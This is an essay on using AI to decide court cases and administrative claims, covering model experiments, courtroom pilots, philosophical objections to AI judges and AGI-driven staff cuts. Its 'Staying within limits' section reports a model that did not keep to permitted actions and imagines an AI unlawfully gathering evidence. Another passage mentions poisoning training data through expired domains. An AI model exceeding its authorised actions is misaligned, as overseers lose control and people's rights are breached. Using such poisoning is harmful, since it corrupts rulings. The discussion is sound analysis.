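Strictness also has advantages. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists several things people mean when they ask judges to be fair, including finding the right law and facts, applying the law whether or not the judge likes the outcome, and having no personal stake. GPT-5 did very well on the second, and unpopular defendants have the most to gain from a judge who ignores how likeable they are.

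Consistency has a drawback when a legal point is doubtful. Suppose 60 of 100 judges would decide the point one way and 40 the other. Some losing parties appeal, and the higher court can compare the reasoning on both sides before it settles the law. If all 100 judges rely on the same model, they may all give the same answer, and the higher court may never see a reasoned ruling for the other side. Posner makes a related point. He told his audience that even for a close call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," and he described human judges as part of a complex institution that would be hard to replicate.

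### From the complaint to the ruling

Both experiments gave the model a finished file and one well-defined question, but a court first has to work out the question and establish the facts. Linna and Linna divide the work into the steps that law students learn as IRAC: identify the issue, find the rule, apply it to the facts and state the conclusion. They note that IRAC leaves out establishing the facts, which is a large part of most trials.

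Each step can involve a lot, even in a small consumer case. Suppose a woman in Finland buys an electric bicycle from a German online shop. The battery fails after five months, and the shop refuses to refund her.

The issue is whether the shop owes her a refund, which is easier to state than the rule is to find. The court must first decide whether it has authority to hear a claim against a German company, and then which country's law applies. Separate European Union regulations govern these two questions. She may also be able to choose the European procedure for small claims, which in Finland only the Helsinki District Court handles. Consumer law overrides the general law of sale if she bought the bicycle for herself, but possibly not if she bought it for a courier business. The court must also use the version of the law that applied at the time, and if parliament has recently changed the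 law, transitional provisions may determine which version that is.

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up legal texts before answering, can help find these rules. Linna and Linna doubt that finding them is enough, because the rules refer to one another and often contain terms that take discretion to apply, such as where a person habitually lives. GPT-5's results in the accident experiment suggest that Linna and Linna may be too pessimistic about choosing between two states' laws, although the model had been told exactly what it had to choose between.

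Applying the rule then requires knowing whether the battery was defective or the owner left it out in the rain. Training a model on more law does not help with this, as Linna and Linna point out, because the answer depends on photographs, repair records and whether the owner is telling the truth. A judge has to rule even if the evidence is weak or the law is unclear, whereas an AI system could refer such a case to a person.

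### Invented cases and unstable answers

The best-known failure of language models in law occurs at the second step, where they sometimes cite cases that do not exist, or cite real cases for things the courts never said. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal mistakes made with AI, which includes nearly 90 cases in California since August 2024, according to the news organisation CalMatters. Most involve lawyers or people representing themselves, but the US Senate has also investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who used AI to draft decisions containing serious factual errors.

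These counts show that mistakes can get past judges and past lawyers whose careers depend on accuracy. They do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings and rulings people have written with AI and corrected in time. Software can easily check whether a cited case exists, but checking whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it is harder and takes some understanding of both.

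Asking a model about an ordinary word or a matter of common knowledge avoids fake citations but creates a different problem. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answers helpful, though they did not decide the case. Another American judge, Joshua Deahl, had to consider whether it is common knowledge that leaving a dog in a hot car harms it. According to the University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People*, he asked ChatGPT, which answered that it was very harmful. For comparison, he asked about a dog left outside in the cold, as in an earlier case, and it replied that the harm depended on several factors. Deahl took the difference as a sign that the harm from a hot car was common knowledge beyond reasonable doubt and the harm from the cold was not.

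Deahl's comparison was sensible, but a chatbot's tone is a poor measure of certainty. The chatbot might have given a firmer answer if the cold night had been described slightly differently. A judge who wants to rely on this method would need to try many wordings and check whether the answer stays the same. The University of Melbourne article raises a deeper objection, that proof beyond reasonable doubt reflects a moral choice about the risk of convicting innocent people. A chatbot's confidence about dogs does not determine how much of that risk to accept.

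People can also influence a model through its training data. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a panel where a speaker cited research by Google scientists showing that someone could plant false information in this data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. A company facing many lawsuits over the same clause would have a reason to do this.

Human judges can be inconsistent too. Wills, a psychologist, notes that the order of evidence can affect even professional judges' decisions in criminal cases. In Posner and Saran's test, GPT-4o was steadier than the judges in one respect, because it reached the same result whether the file made the defendant look good or bad. But they did not vary how well the parties wrote. That matters when one side has a law firm and the other fills in the court form alone, since a fluent argument may persuade a model more than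 a clumsy one with the same content.

Fluency also makes a model's own rulings hard to assess. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, accepts that AI can present facts, summarise evidence and state the law as a judge would, but denies that it can take on the judge's role. Posner warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. This weakens any test based on how persuasive an opinion is, such as the one the legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed. A human judge's stated reasons can also differ from the real ones, as the "official story" implies, but lawyers can question a judge at a hearing, and they know from past rulings how that judge tends to decide.

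### What American judges use it for

A majority of federal judges in the United States now use AI tools in some part of their work. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes the university's survey of a random sample of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Random sampling makes the result more reliable than surveys of volunteers. Among judges who used AI, 30% used it most often for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Fewer than 5% said they mainly used it to inform or make decisions.

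Research is harder to separate from decision-making than these categories suggest. When a judge asks a model for the leading cases on a point, the model's answer determines which arguments the judge considers first. Judges may also be reluctant to report that a chatbot helped them decide.

Higher courts have begun to warn about this. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI in some of his work on a Texas election case. The court was not sure whether that was the case before it. It quoted a senator's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not come to believe that judges outsource their decisions (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026).

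### Learned Hand in California

Los Angeles has gone further by giving judges software that can draft rulings. The software, made by a company called Learned Hand, combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, calls an AI clerk. It summarises motions (the parties' formal requests to the court), writes research memos and drafts tentative rulings. It can also imitate a particular judge's style from samples of their writing.

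The Los Angeles County Superior Court began its pilot in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, half a dozen civil judges received access, and the pilot runs into early 2027. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement and mainly uses the software to write research memos in civil and probate cases. Klapper says courts in ten states use it. They include the Michigan Supreme Court, which uses it to review requests for permission to appeal.

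To prevent invented citations, the software checks each sentence of a draft against the cited case and links to the source so the judge can read it. These measures address the errors that are easiest to detect. The company says it also tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published the results when CalMatters reported on the pilots.

The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before adopting it. Critics worry more that the draft will sway judges who do review it than that judges will skip the review. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that even a human clerk's proposed ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A judge who has not used the software said that the AI's conclusion becomes a reference point even for a judge who rejects it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it resembles the automation bias that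 led radiologists to accept wrong suggestions.

Hochman's comparison also gives the court its best reply, since judges have relied on clerks' drafts for generations. But a judge can ask a clerk what nearly changed the clerk's mind. The same software could also lead every judge in the county towards the same mistake, whereas clerks' mistakes vary.

A spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing the software on motions that judges had already decided, and that it was months or years away from using it. The contract also allows tests on live cases. Testing on decided motions is a safe way to learn whether the software's drafts agree with judges' rulings, but it cannot show whether a draft would anchor judges' decisions, because the judges ruled without seeing one. To measure anchoring, the court would need some judges to rule on a motion with the draft and others to rule on the same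 motion without it.

People may never find out that a court used AI on their case. Both counties' policies require disclosure only when AI has written a document entirely, so a judge who changes a few sentences of an AI draft need not mention it. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew that it was testing the software on their cases. People who don't know that a draft came from software have little chance of contesting how it was produced.

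The contract also covers motions to suppress evidence in criminal trials and motions to challenge a conviction. Some judges told CalMatters that colleagues had suggested using the software on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners argue that racial bias affected their conviction or sentence. The court and Klapper deny planning this, although the court confirmed that the contract permits it. These petitions can depend on what a prosecutor implied by a certain word, and public defenders doubt that AI could recognise the implication. A language model has a better chance than any earlier software did, but its own biases could also do the most damage in these cases.

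Klapper concedes that his software may be biased but argues that, unlike a judge, it can be tested. He is right about the testing, since a court can run the same petition through a model a thousand times, changing only the prisoner's race. But a court that accepts this argument should see the test results before it extends the contract.

### Arbitration, Brazil and China

Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to have someone other than a court settle their dispute, may adopt AI decision-makers sooner than courts do. Posner expects this because AI could make decisions much cheaper and faster. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it.

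These limits remove several difficulties that Linna and Linna describe and that a custody dispute would still present. Witnesses don't give evidence in person, so nobody has to judge their manner. The parties have chosen the procedure, and construction disputes tend to raise the same questions about delays, defects and payment. The stakes are mostly money, which a later award can return.

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazil's courts are building their own generative AI systems to cope with the world's highest rate of litigation. Many of the cases are nearly identical, so judges repeatedly write almost the same judgment. Central leadership and a shift to digital records made it possible to introduce AI on a large scale.

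Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted new rules in 2025 that sort judicial uses of AI by risk. Courts may not use AI to predict from someone's personality traits whether they will reoffend, and high-risk uses require additional safeguards. Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil, served on the working group that helped write the rules, so she knows them well but is not an independent observer.

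China has gone further towards automating the ruling itself. Its courts use a system that finds similar past cases, analyses them and drafts judgments, and some regions offer what Ferrari and her co-authors call "robojudges". The government wants China to lead in AI and wants judgments to be more uniform across a very large court system. Software can deliver uniformity more easily than fairness in an unusual case, because if it drafts from similar past cases, it will tend to treat a new case as one of them.

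Reports of time saved are common but not very informative. Ferrari and colleagues cite IBM's claim that some systems cut case processing time by more than half, but IBM sells AI to institutions. Even if the claim is accurate, a court also needs to know how many of the faster rulings were wrong.

The public is less uniformly hostile to these systems than critics often assume. Ferrari and colleagues describe an American survey in which, when a judge used AI, Black participants gave higher ratings for legitimacy and fair procedure than white and Hispanic participants did. People who expect bias from judges may see software as some protection against it, but a model that has learned from those judges' opinions could reproduce the bias.

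### Adopting AI without claiming it is human-level

None of these institutions needs to claim that its model matches a skilled judge at every task. One approach is to have a person make the decisions. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales takes this approach in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, which says AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". The statement guides senior judges, the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on training, pilots and governance, and calls for strict safeguards and robust testing.

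Under that formula, officials could describe AI as support for a judge who uses it to build a timeline and still makes nearly all of the decision, or for one who signs its draft ruling after a quick reading and makes very little of it. In the second case, the problems of human review return, and they may be worse because a draft ruling, unlike a bail score, includes persuasive reasons.

The other approach is to limit the kinds of cases the model decides, as the American Arbitration Association does by accepting only construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. This approach doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert, and it lets the institution test the model on many similar cases. But the institution has to keep to the limit, and unusual cases within it, such as a dispute over a late roofing payment that turns out to involve a forged signature, have to be rare or easy to spot.

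Both approaches count against the claim that safe automation requires human-level AI, at least for decision support and for narrow classes of dispute. They offer less support for letting a model decide any case a court hears. In Los Angeles, one contract covers both the approval of a class-action settlement and a prisoner's claim of racial bias, which shows how easily one use can lead to the other. Good results on settlements would be very weak evidence of how the software would handle the prisoner's claim.

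## Whether human-level AI would be enough

The argument for human-level AI concludes that institutions need such AI to automate high-stakes decisions safely. Even if that is true, human-level AI may not be enough. Bullock and colleagues write that good governance with AGI would demand widespread automation, which requires that human-level AI be enough. To test this, suppose that an AI does the intellectual work of a judge or a caseworker as well as a skilled person does.

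### A contest between judges

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argued for letting such an AI decide cases. He wrote before software could draft a competent ruling, so his essay is a thought experiment. He argues mainly that a court should assess an AI by the opinions it writes, whatever process produces them. He compares judging with medical diagnosis, where he thinks people should use a reliable machine whether or not they would call it intelligent.

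He begins with a program that writes legal briefs as persuasively as a good lawyer. A brief can argue for either side, so the program can also draft an opinion for each possible outcome of a case. It then estimates which draft would persuade the most readers and issues that one as its ruling. He argues that once someone has built an AI advocate, building an AI judge takes only a little more work.

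Volokh would test the program in a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and perhaps ten average judges decide the same ten or so cases. A panel of experienced evaluators, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It doesn't have to match the best judge, because the best judge cannot hear every case. For a seat on the Supreme Court, though, he would compare it with respected appeal judges.

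The program would start as an assistant whose drafts a judge checks. If judges almost never had to correct it, the court would promote it, much as a law firm stops checking every brief once it makes an associate a partner. Businesses could try AI judges first in private arbitration. Volokh thinks American courts would need a constitutional amendment to use them, because the Constitution assumes judges are human.

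Human-level AI would pass this contest almost by definition. The dispute is over what passing would prove.

### From persuasive to right

Volokh uses persuasion as the standard because lawyers often disagree about which ruling is correct, so there is no answer key. By "persuade" he means that the evaluators come to agree with the ruling, not just that they admire the writing. Evaluators who agree with a ruling believe it is correct, so he asks how they could call a judge who keeps convincing them bad at judging.

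They could not say so consistently, but they could still be wrong. Suppose the program drafts two opinions in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, one in favor of each. If each evaluator read only one opinion, 70% would agree with the one for the landlord and 75% with the one for the tenant. At least 45% would therefore agree with whichever opinion they received. The program rules for the tenant because of the five-point difference, which may mean only that it is easier to write a good opinion for the tenant.

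A court could reduce this problem by showing the evaluators the best opinion for each side. Volokh describes a similar arrangement in which a judge reads an AI assistant's draft for every outcome and picks one. He also trusts retired judges to resist manipulation because they spent decades listening to lawyers. That experience should help, but it came from human lawyers, whereas the program he proposes would choose its words by estimating what persuades people like them.

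An opinion can also persuade by leaving out an awkward fact. For fact-finding, Volokh proposes a different test, in which the program and experienced judges watch recorded testimony and read documents from cases where the testers know the truth. The testers might have conclusive evidence that emerged later, or evidence they have held back. This is a better test than persuasion because it has right answers. He concedes that the cases would not represent all disputes, since in many disputes nobody learns what happened.

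Ten cases would also be far too few to reveal rare but serious errors. A court could use thousands if it could find enough evaluators to read them. Even then, a program that matched the average judge would be safe only in the comparative sense.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some critics would reject an AI judge even if every ruling were correct. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines two creatures who can predict a human judge's decisions word for word. The Martian uses physics to calculate them from the position of every particle in the universe, while the syntax monster uses statistical patterns in everything people have written. A court gives them the judge's job, and one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

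Tom asks why he should pay. If they answer truthfully, the Martian can say only that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster can say only that certain words tend to follow others. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away, because neither answer gives him a reason to pay. He argues the same is true of any AI that reaches its rulings through correlations, however accurate it becomes. Such an AI can print an excellent legal argument under its ruling, but it did not base the ruling on that argument.

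He limits this requirement to decisions that ought to rest on reasons of this kind. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody expects a forecast to rest on what ought to happen. He also sets a low standard for human judges. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule still meets it, because "the rule says so" is at least an attempt to justify the order.

Volokh had anticipated part of this. He asks an AI judge only for persuasive reasons that support its result, and avoids saying that it should explain why it reached that result. He points out that human judges often cannot tell why they believed one witness over another, and that they too write their explanations afterwards.

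Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges never really decided for reasons, this would discredit human courts without making AI ones acceptable. He adds that in many disputes several outcomes are defensible, and one of them becomes right partly because it was reached through a fair process. An argument attached to the ruling afterwards cannot supply that process. A human judge could supply it by considering each case afresh, but then the AI's ruling would be redundant. He admits that juries are a problem for his view because they give no reasons, and tentatively answers that each juror still has reasons, even if they remain secret.

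Whether any of this applies to human-level AI depends on how that AI works. Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets aside AGI with "a mind of its own" as science fiction and limits his argument to systems developed along the same lines as today's data-driven software. But human-level AI is defined by what it can do, so developers might build it with today's methods, and he would presumably still object to the result.

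His objection would then depend on a doubtful inference from how a system learned to how it decides. A child learns what a promise is partly from patterns in how people talk, and she can later keep a promise because she made it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says his argument would hold even if machines fully understood what they wrote. But if a machine understood a rule and ruled against Tom because of it, it is hard to see what its decision would lack. His argument works only if we assume, as he does, that the machine never decides that way.

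Engineers can test part of this assumption. They can change the legal rule in Tom's file and see whether the ruling changes, or change his name and see whether the ruling stays the same. They can also remove the fact the AI cited as its reason. If the ruling doesn't change, that fact was probably not the real basis for it. These tests would not satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi, because the syntax monster would also pass them by predicting how a judge would react to each change.

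Explanations that give an AI's actual reasons would protect people who rely on a court's reasons. Suppose a court uses an AI to decide cases and says that Tom must pay because he signed a contract. Ana has not signed hers, so she assumes she owes nothing. If the AI actually ruled against Tom for some other reason, it may rule against Ana next week. A program that picks the most persuasive explanation for each case separately does not protect her unless someone also checks that the AI's rulings are consistent with one another.

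### The authority to decide

Being good at judging does not give a person authority over others, and the same may be true of an AI. A retired judge might decide a case better than the judge on the bench, but her ruling would not be binding.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by AI could have the same authority as human law even if the AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. He calls this the "hard" problem and calls problems such as accuracy, transparency and bias "easy", borrowing the terms from the philosopher David Chalmers's work on consciousness. The easy problems may be very difficult in practice, but we can imagine what would solve them.

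Avery contrasts law with surgery. If a robot removes an appendix properly, nobody doubts that the patient has had an appendectomy. But a ruling's authority may depend on people having deliberated and taken part in making it. He regards this as an open question and wants scholars to treat it as a field of research.

Paar is more certain that AI judges would fail. She argues that a written opinion is part of a process in which a judge hears the witnesses, interprets the law, decides and then justifies the decision. A text produced without that process is therefore not a judicial opinion, even if it sounds like one. But she does not think constitutions reserve the office of judge for humans simply because they are human, and she is more open than Volokh on that point. Many of the failings she finds in today's AI, such as a poor grasp of what witnesses mean, would disappear if AI matched skilled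 people, but her claim that the process matters would still apply.

Huq considered whether the accuracy of decisions, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the wish for individual treatment, or harm to third parties could justify a general right to a human decision. He concluded that none of these supports a right that covers every kind of decision. He would prefer people to have a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. Human-level AI would strengthen his case, since it could listen to a claimant, answer her questions and give reasons in plain words.

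In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that an agency should compare software with human officials rather than with an ideal, and should decide case by case whether the software would do better. Human officials get tired, forget things and have prejudices, and committees fall into groupthink. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects AI because it makes mistakes or is hard to understand. It does not help with the case of the retired judge, because the quality of her rulings was not the problem.

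She lacks an appointment, and a legislature could appoint an AI. But an appointment may not be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A judge who jails someone for drunk driving could go to jail for it too, but an AI could not, however intelligent it was.

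The strength of their argument depends on how closely judges must share the risks of the people before them. A judge with no children can decide custody disputes, and a wealthy one can rule on welfare claims. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers a similar argument, that judges must belong to the community they judge, by pointing to colonial courts, whose judges came from elsewhere and were still able to judge. But colonial courts are a weak example of legitimate judging.

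Public acceptance is a separate matter. Avery cites evidence that people see law as less authoritative when a machine has written it. Volokh grants that public rejection might be reason enough not to have AI judges, but he expects attitudes to change with experience. American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in a 1969 poll to 60% by 1978, the year of the first birth by that method. Approval of AI judges might rise in the same way, although people can also get used to an institution that treats them unjustly.

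The public may care more about cost than about theory. Volokh notes that many people cannot afford a lawyer and that courts are slow, and he thinks cheap, fast rulings would overcome much of the unease about AI judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that courts are slow because governments underfund them, so AI judges are not the only way to shorten the queues. He is right that governments could pay for more judges, though a government that expects AGI soon may prefer to cut their number. But a tenant who has waited two years for a hearing has no control over that decision, and a sound ruling from an AI may be better for her than no ruling.

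### Goals with no common measure

Even an AI whose authority people accepted would need to know what to aim for. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi apply to AI an argument from the computer scientist Benjamin Recht and from *Public Administration* (1950), a textbook by Herbert Simon, Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson. The argument is that if two goals share no common measure, nobody can optimise both, and people have to settle the balance between them politically.

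Suppose a human-level AI works out what would happen in a year under four possible bail policies.

| Policy | People jailed needlessly | Violent crimes by people released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 10 |
| Moderate | 120 | 16 |
| Lenient | 50 | 30 |
| Careless | 130 | 20 |

The AI can reject the careless policy because the moderate one is better in both columns. To choose among the other three, it needs to know how many needless detentions are as bad as one violent crime. The strict policy does the least harm if the answer is more than about 13, the moderate policy if it is between 5 and 13, and the lenient policy if it is below 5.

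No amount of data about defendants contains that number. The AI could ask the public, but people would disagree, and someone would have to decide whose answers count and how to combine them. It could infer the number past judges seem to have used, but different judges used different numbers, and the public never voted on any of those numbers. The two columns also count mostly different people, so a gain for one group does not compensate the other.

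A defender of automation could reply that human judges face the same problem and solve it privately. If a legislature sets the number and an AI applies it, everyone can at least see it and argue about it. This would be an improvement over a system in which the answer depends on which judge hears the case.

But legislators can often pass a law because it leaves such a number out. They can agree that a court should detain anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" while disagreeing about what that means, and the courts then work out the meaning over many cases. If the software needs an exact figure first, legislators may be unable to pass the law. Voters can also change their minds, so any figure has to remain open to revision.

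The same choice is implicit in the contest between judges. Volokh says that his test can "maximize whatever we want to maximize", including compassion, if the evaluators look for it. Whoever picks the evaluators therefore picks what the AI will pursue. A panel of former prosecutors and a panel of former public defenders might well pass different programs.

With some hesitation, Avery puts conflicts between measures of fairness among the easy problems, because we can describe a solution. It would combine technical work with policy choices that people make in public and revisit over time. On that description, more intelligent software can supply only the technical part.

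### Staying within limits

Officials also have to stay within their powers. A caseworker is allowed to check a claimant's earnings but not to read her private messages, even if they would show that she is lying. A human-level AI would know such limits as well as any lawyer does, but it might not obey them.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in internal safety tests the model did not reliably keep to the actions it had permission to take. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed other incidents in 2026 in which their models went beyond what the companies had authorised.

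OpenAI had already paused training of its latest models that month. The company said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September OpenAI and five other companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. A court or agency that buys such a model would still depend largely on the developer's own tests.

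One model's failures show that greater ability does not automatically bring obedience, though more capable systems will not necessarily all misbehave, and OpenAI did find this problem before release. Greater ability can even make disobedience more harmful, because a more capable system can find more ways to reach its goal. For example, an AI that has to establish whether a claimant lives alone might look for a neighbour's doorbell recordings. Even if its answer were correct, the agency would have obtained it unlawfully.

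Institutions can respond by limiting what the AI can do. A court could give it a case file and let it return a ruling, with no access to the internet or other records. This would prevent many abuses even if the AI were inclined to commit them. But the AI also could not make enquiries, which is how a good caseworker finds out that a bridge was closed. An agency that wants the AI to investigate has to give it more access and trust it to use that access properly.

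Human officials exceed their powers too, but most of them fear dismissal or prosecution, and their colleagues may report them. Those pressures may have no effect on an AI, so the institution would have to build other checks, such as a record of every file the AI opens, which a separate auditor can inspect.

### One judge in every court

Volokh observes that if one model proves better than the rest, versions of it might end up deciding every case in a jurisdiction. He regards this as one of the most serious practical problems with AI judges. He cites an account of Chicago in the 1970s and 1980s in which half the judges of a huge court system could be bought or pressured. But a briber had to find and pay each of those judges, while someone who secretly altered a shared program could decide thousands of cases at once.

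Litigants could also exploit the program without breaking into it. It might have learned to favour a phrase that happened to appear in many winning briefs. Volokh imagines a party running thousands of versions of its argument through the program to find the wording that wins. Rich litigants already rehearse before mock juries, but they can't test nearly as many versions that way. Keeping the program secret would make this harder, but it would also stop outsiders from checking the program for bias.

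Shared errors would weaken appeals as well. Suppose each judge gets 10% of a difficult type of case wrong, and every case goes on appeal to three other judges, who decide by majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the three are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, they will be wrong in 10% of cases, so appeals won't reduce the error rate. Human judges have similar training and some of the same prejudices, so the error rate of real appeals falls between these figures.

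The problem grows if AI takes on other legal work. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt describes how AI agents may come to be subject to the law, use it (for example, by making contracts and going to court), and write, interpret and enforce it. Legal systems normally give these jobs to different people so that each can catch the others' mistakes. If a defendant's AI lawyer and the AI judge are the same model, they will probably overlook the same arguments.

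Volokh thought AI judges might make brief-writers unnecessary, since the judge could find the arguments itself. But he allowed that a brief-writing program designed differently from the judge might notice something the judge had missed. If AI ever decides cases on its own, that may be the best reason to keep advocates. A court could also use models from several developers, with a different one for appeals, although models trained on similar texts may still share some errors.

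### What better AI could and could not answer

"Better" can mean more capable or more dependable, and a system can become one without becoming the other. The table sorts the objections taking both meanings into account.

| Objection | Could better AI answer it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive ruling may be wrong | Mostly | Tests with known answers, and evaluators who see both sides |
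| The stated reasons may not be the real ones | Perhaps, if its rulings depended on the reasons it gave | Checks that rulings are consistent from case to case |
| AI may exceed its powers | Yes, if it becomes more dependable as well as more capable | Restricted access and independent audits |
| One model repeats its errors everywhere | Only partly | Different models, and people outside the system who can challenge it |
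| AI may lack the authority to judge | No | A lawful appointment, and public agreement that this is enough |
| Some goals have no common measure | No | A political decision that people can later change |

The fourth row depends on how good the AI becomes. A model that made no errors would have none to repeat everywhere it was used, but human-level AI would still make mistakes, if only because some facts about people's futures aren't in any records. Until a model is close to perfect, improving its accuracy also makes it more tempting to use that same model everywhere.

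The last two objections do not rule out automation. Legislatures already settle trade-offs for human officials and decide who may hold office. They could authorise an AI to recalculate welfare payments under a published formula without deciding whether an AI could ever sentence someone to prison. But the legislature would still have to grant the authority and choose the goals, however intelligent the AI was.

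## Planning on artificial general intelligence, and the miracle objection

An agency can prepare for human-level AI cheaply, for instance by keeping its case records in a format that future software could read. Dismissing its caseworkers because it expects AI to replace them is much riskier, since the agency then needs the AI to arrive on time. The miracle objection applies mainly to plans that depend on such timing.

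### AGI as the default official

Bullock and colleagues' conclusion that AGI would become the default decision-maker rests partly on their definition of AGI. If AGI is at least as good as people at every decision-making task, and software is cheap to copy, it will beat human officials on quality, cost and scale. This may well follow, but an agency can't use it to predict when such AI will exist.

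In one example from Bullock and colleagues, AI takes over the work of a policy analyst. One AI agent reviews the licensing rules, another checks the case law, and a third contacts outsiders for missing data. A human administrator then approves or rejects the combined recommendation. Bullock and colleagues also expect AGI to make some decisions fairer. They think rule-based systems have treated marginalised groups harshly partly because those systems could not recognise special circumstances, and that a more general system might recognise them.

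The paper acknowledges several dangers, including the difficulty of punishing an AI and the spread of one model's errors across many agencies, but its main concern is central control. If AI agents replace thousands of officials, the few people who direct the agents may end up making decisions that used to involve many people. The paper calls such centralization incompatible with the institutions that support free societies. It also describes the opposite danger, that companies or private groups with AGI could become too powerful for a state to govern.

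Another danger is perfect enforcement. In 2022 Tesla had to recall a version of its self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. The law forbids this, but police officers usually ignore it when it is harmless. Software makes every breach visible, so a rule that was tolerable because officials rarely enforced it can become oppressive. A welfare agency could use software to penalise every claimant who reports their wages a day late.

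Bullock and colleagues' argument is about what to do once AGI exists, so the miracle objection does little to weaken it. They don't advise governments to dismiss staff before AGI arrives.

### DOGE and the year 2026

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, cut large parts of the US federal workforce during Donald Trump's second term. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell summarises an argument he made with Shalizi that speculation about AGI helped cause DOGE. Some people around the project saw bureaucracy mainly as a chain of command that distorts the leader's orders. To people with that view, AI agents that do exactly as they are told look like the solution, and AGI looks like a way to have them do everything.

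Farrell and Shalizi report that shortly after Trump's election in 2024, one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of expert staff would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway.

This was a single remark by an unnamed person, and it doesn't show what the people who ordered the cuts believed. Farrell and Shalizi say the cuts had many causes, and Farrell would be startled if Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had been reading technology-inspired manifestos. But the remark clearly illustrates a plan that depends on AGI arriving by a certain date. If AGI came late, the government would have neither the experts nor a replacement for them.

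Farrell also distinguishes DOGE's supporters, who wanted officials to respond to the people at the top, from the many reformers who want to free officials from red tape so that they can respond to the public. Some of the same technology could help both groups, so an official can want better software without wanting staff cuts.

### "Then a miracle occurs"

The miracle objection gets its name from an old cartoon in which a scientist fills the gap between two sets of equations with the words "then a miracle occurs". Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, applied the joke to AGI in his 2025 piece *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*. He was responding to the columnist Ezra Klein, who had written that AGI was probably close. Karpf was suspicious of the prediction because it was so convenient, though he did not claim to know it was wrong.

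One of Karpf's examples is air traffic control. Existing AI could not replace controllers, although he thought future AI plausibly might. A government that has wrecked its aviation agency therefore needs that AI to arrive soon, and he thought relying on this should inspire "an avalanche of Congressional hearings". His other main example is the administrative state, the agencies that carry out the law. Dismantling them looks like an opportunity only to someone confident that machines will improve fast enough to do their work.

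Karpf does not discuss courts, hospitals or welfare offices, but his objection mostly applies to them too, because they also depend on experienced people who take years to train. The main difference is that a shortage of controllers quickly grounds flights, while a court can let cases pile up and a welfare office can refuse valid claims for years before the government admits the problem. Robodebt lasted more than four years. An early cut in these institutions may therefore do more damage before anyone reverses it.

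Karpf's essay contains two objections. Other critics add a third, that AGI is impossible or too vague to plan for. The three objections need different answers.

One objection is that people believe in AGI because they need it. Karpf imagines them reasoning that "AGI must be coming soon, because it has to". He also notes that industry insiders tend to believe in AGI and have money at stake. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* quotes an extreme example from Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was investing in AI infrastructure. In January 2025, he promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems nobody had imagined solving.

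This is a good reason to discount what such people say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. In 2020 governments badly needed a vaccine against Covid-19, and they had one within a year. But they kept their hospitals open in the meantime, because needing something is no guide to when it will come.

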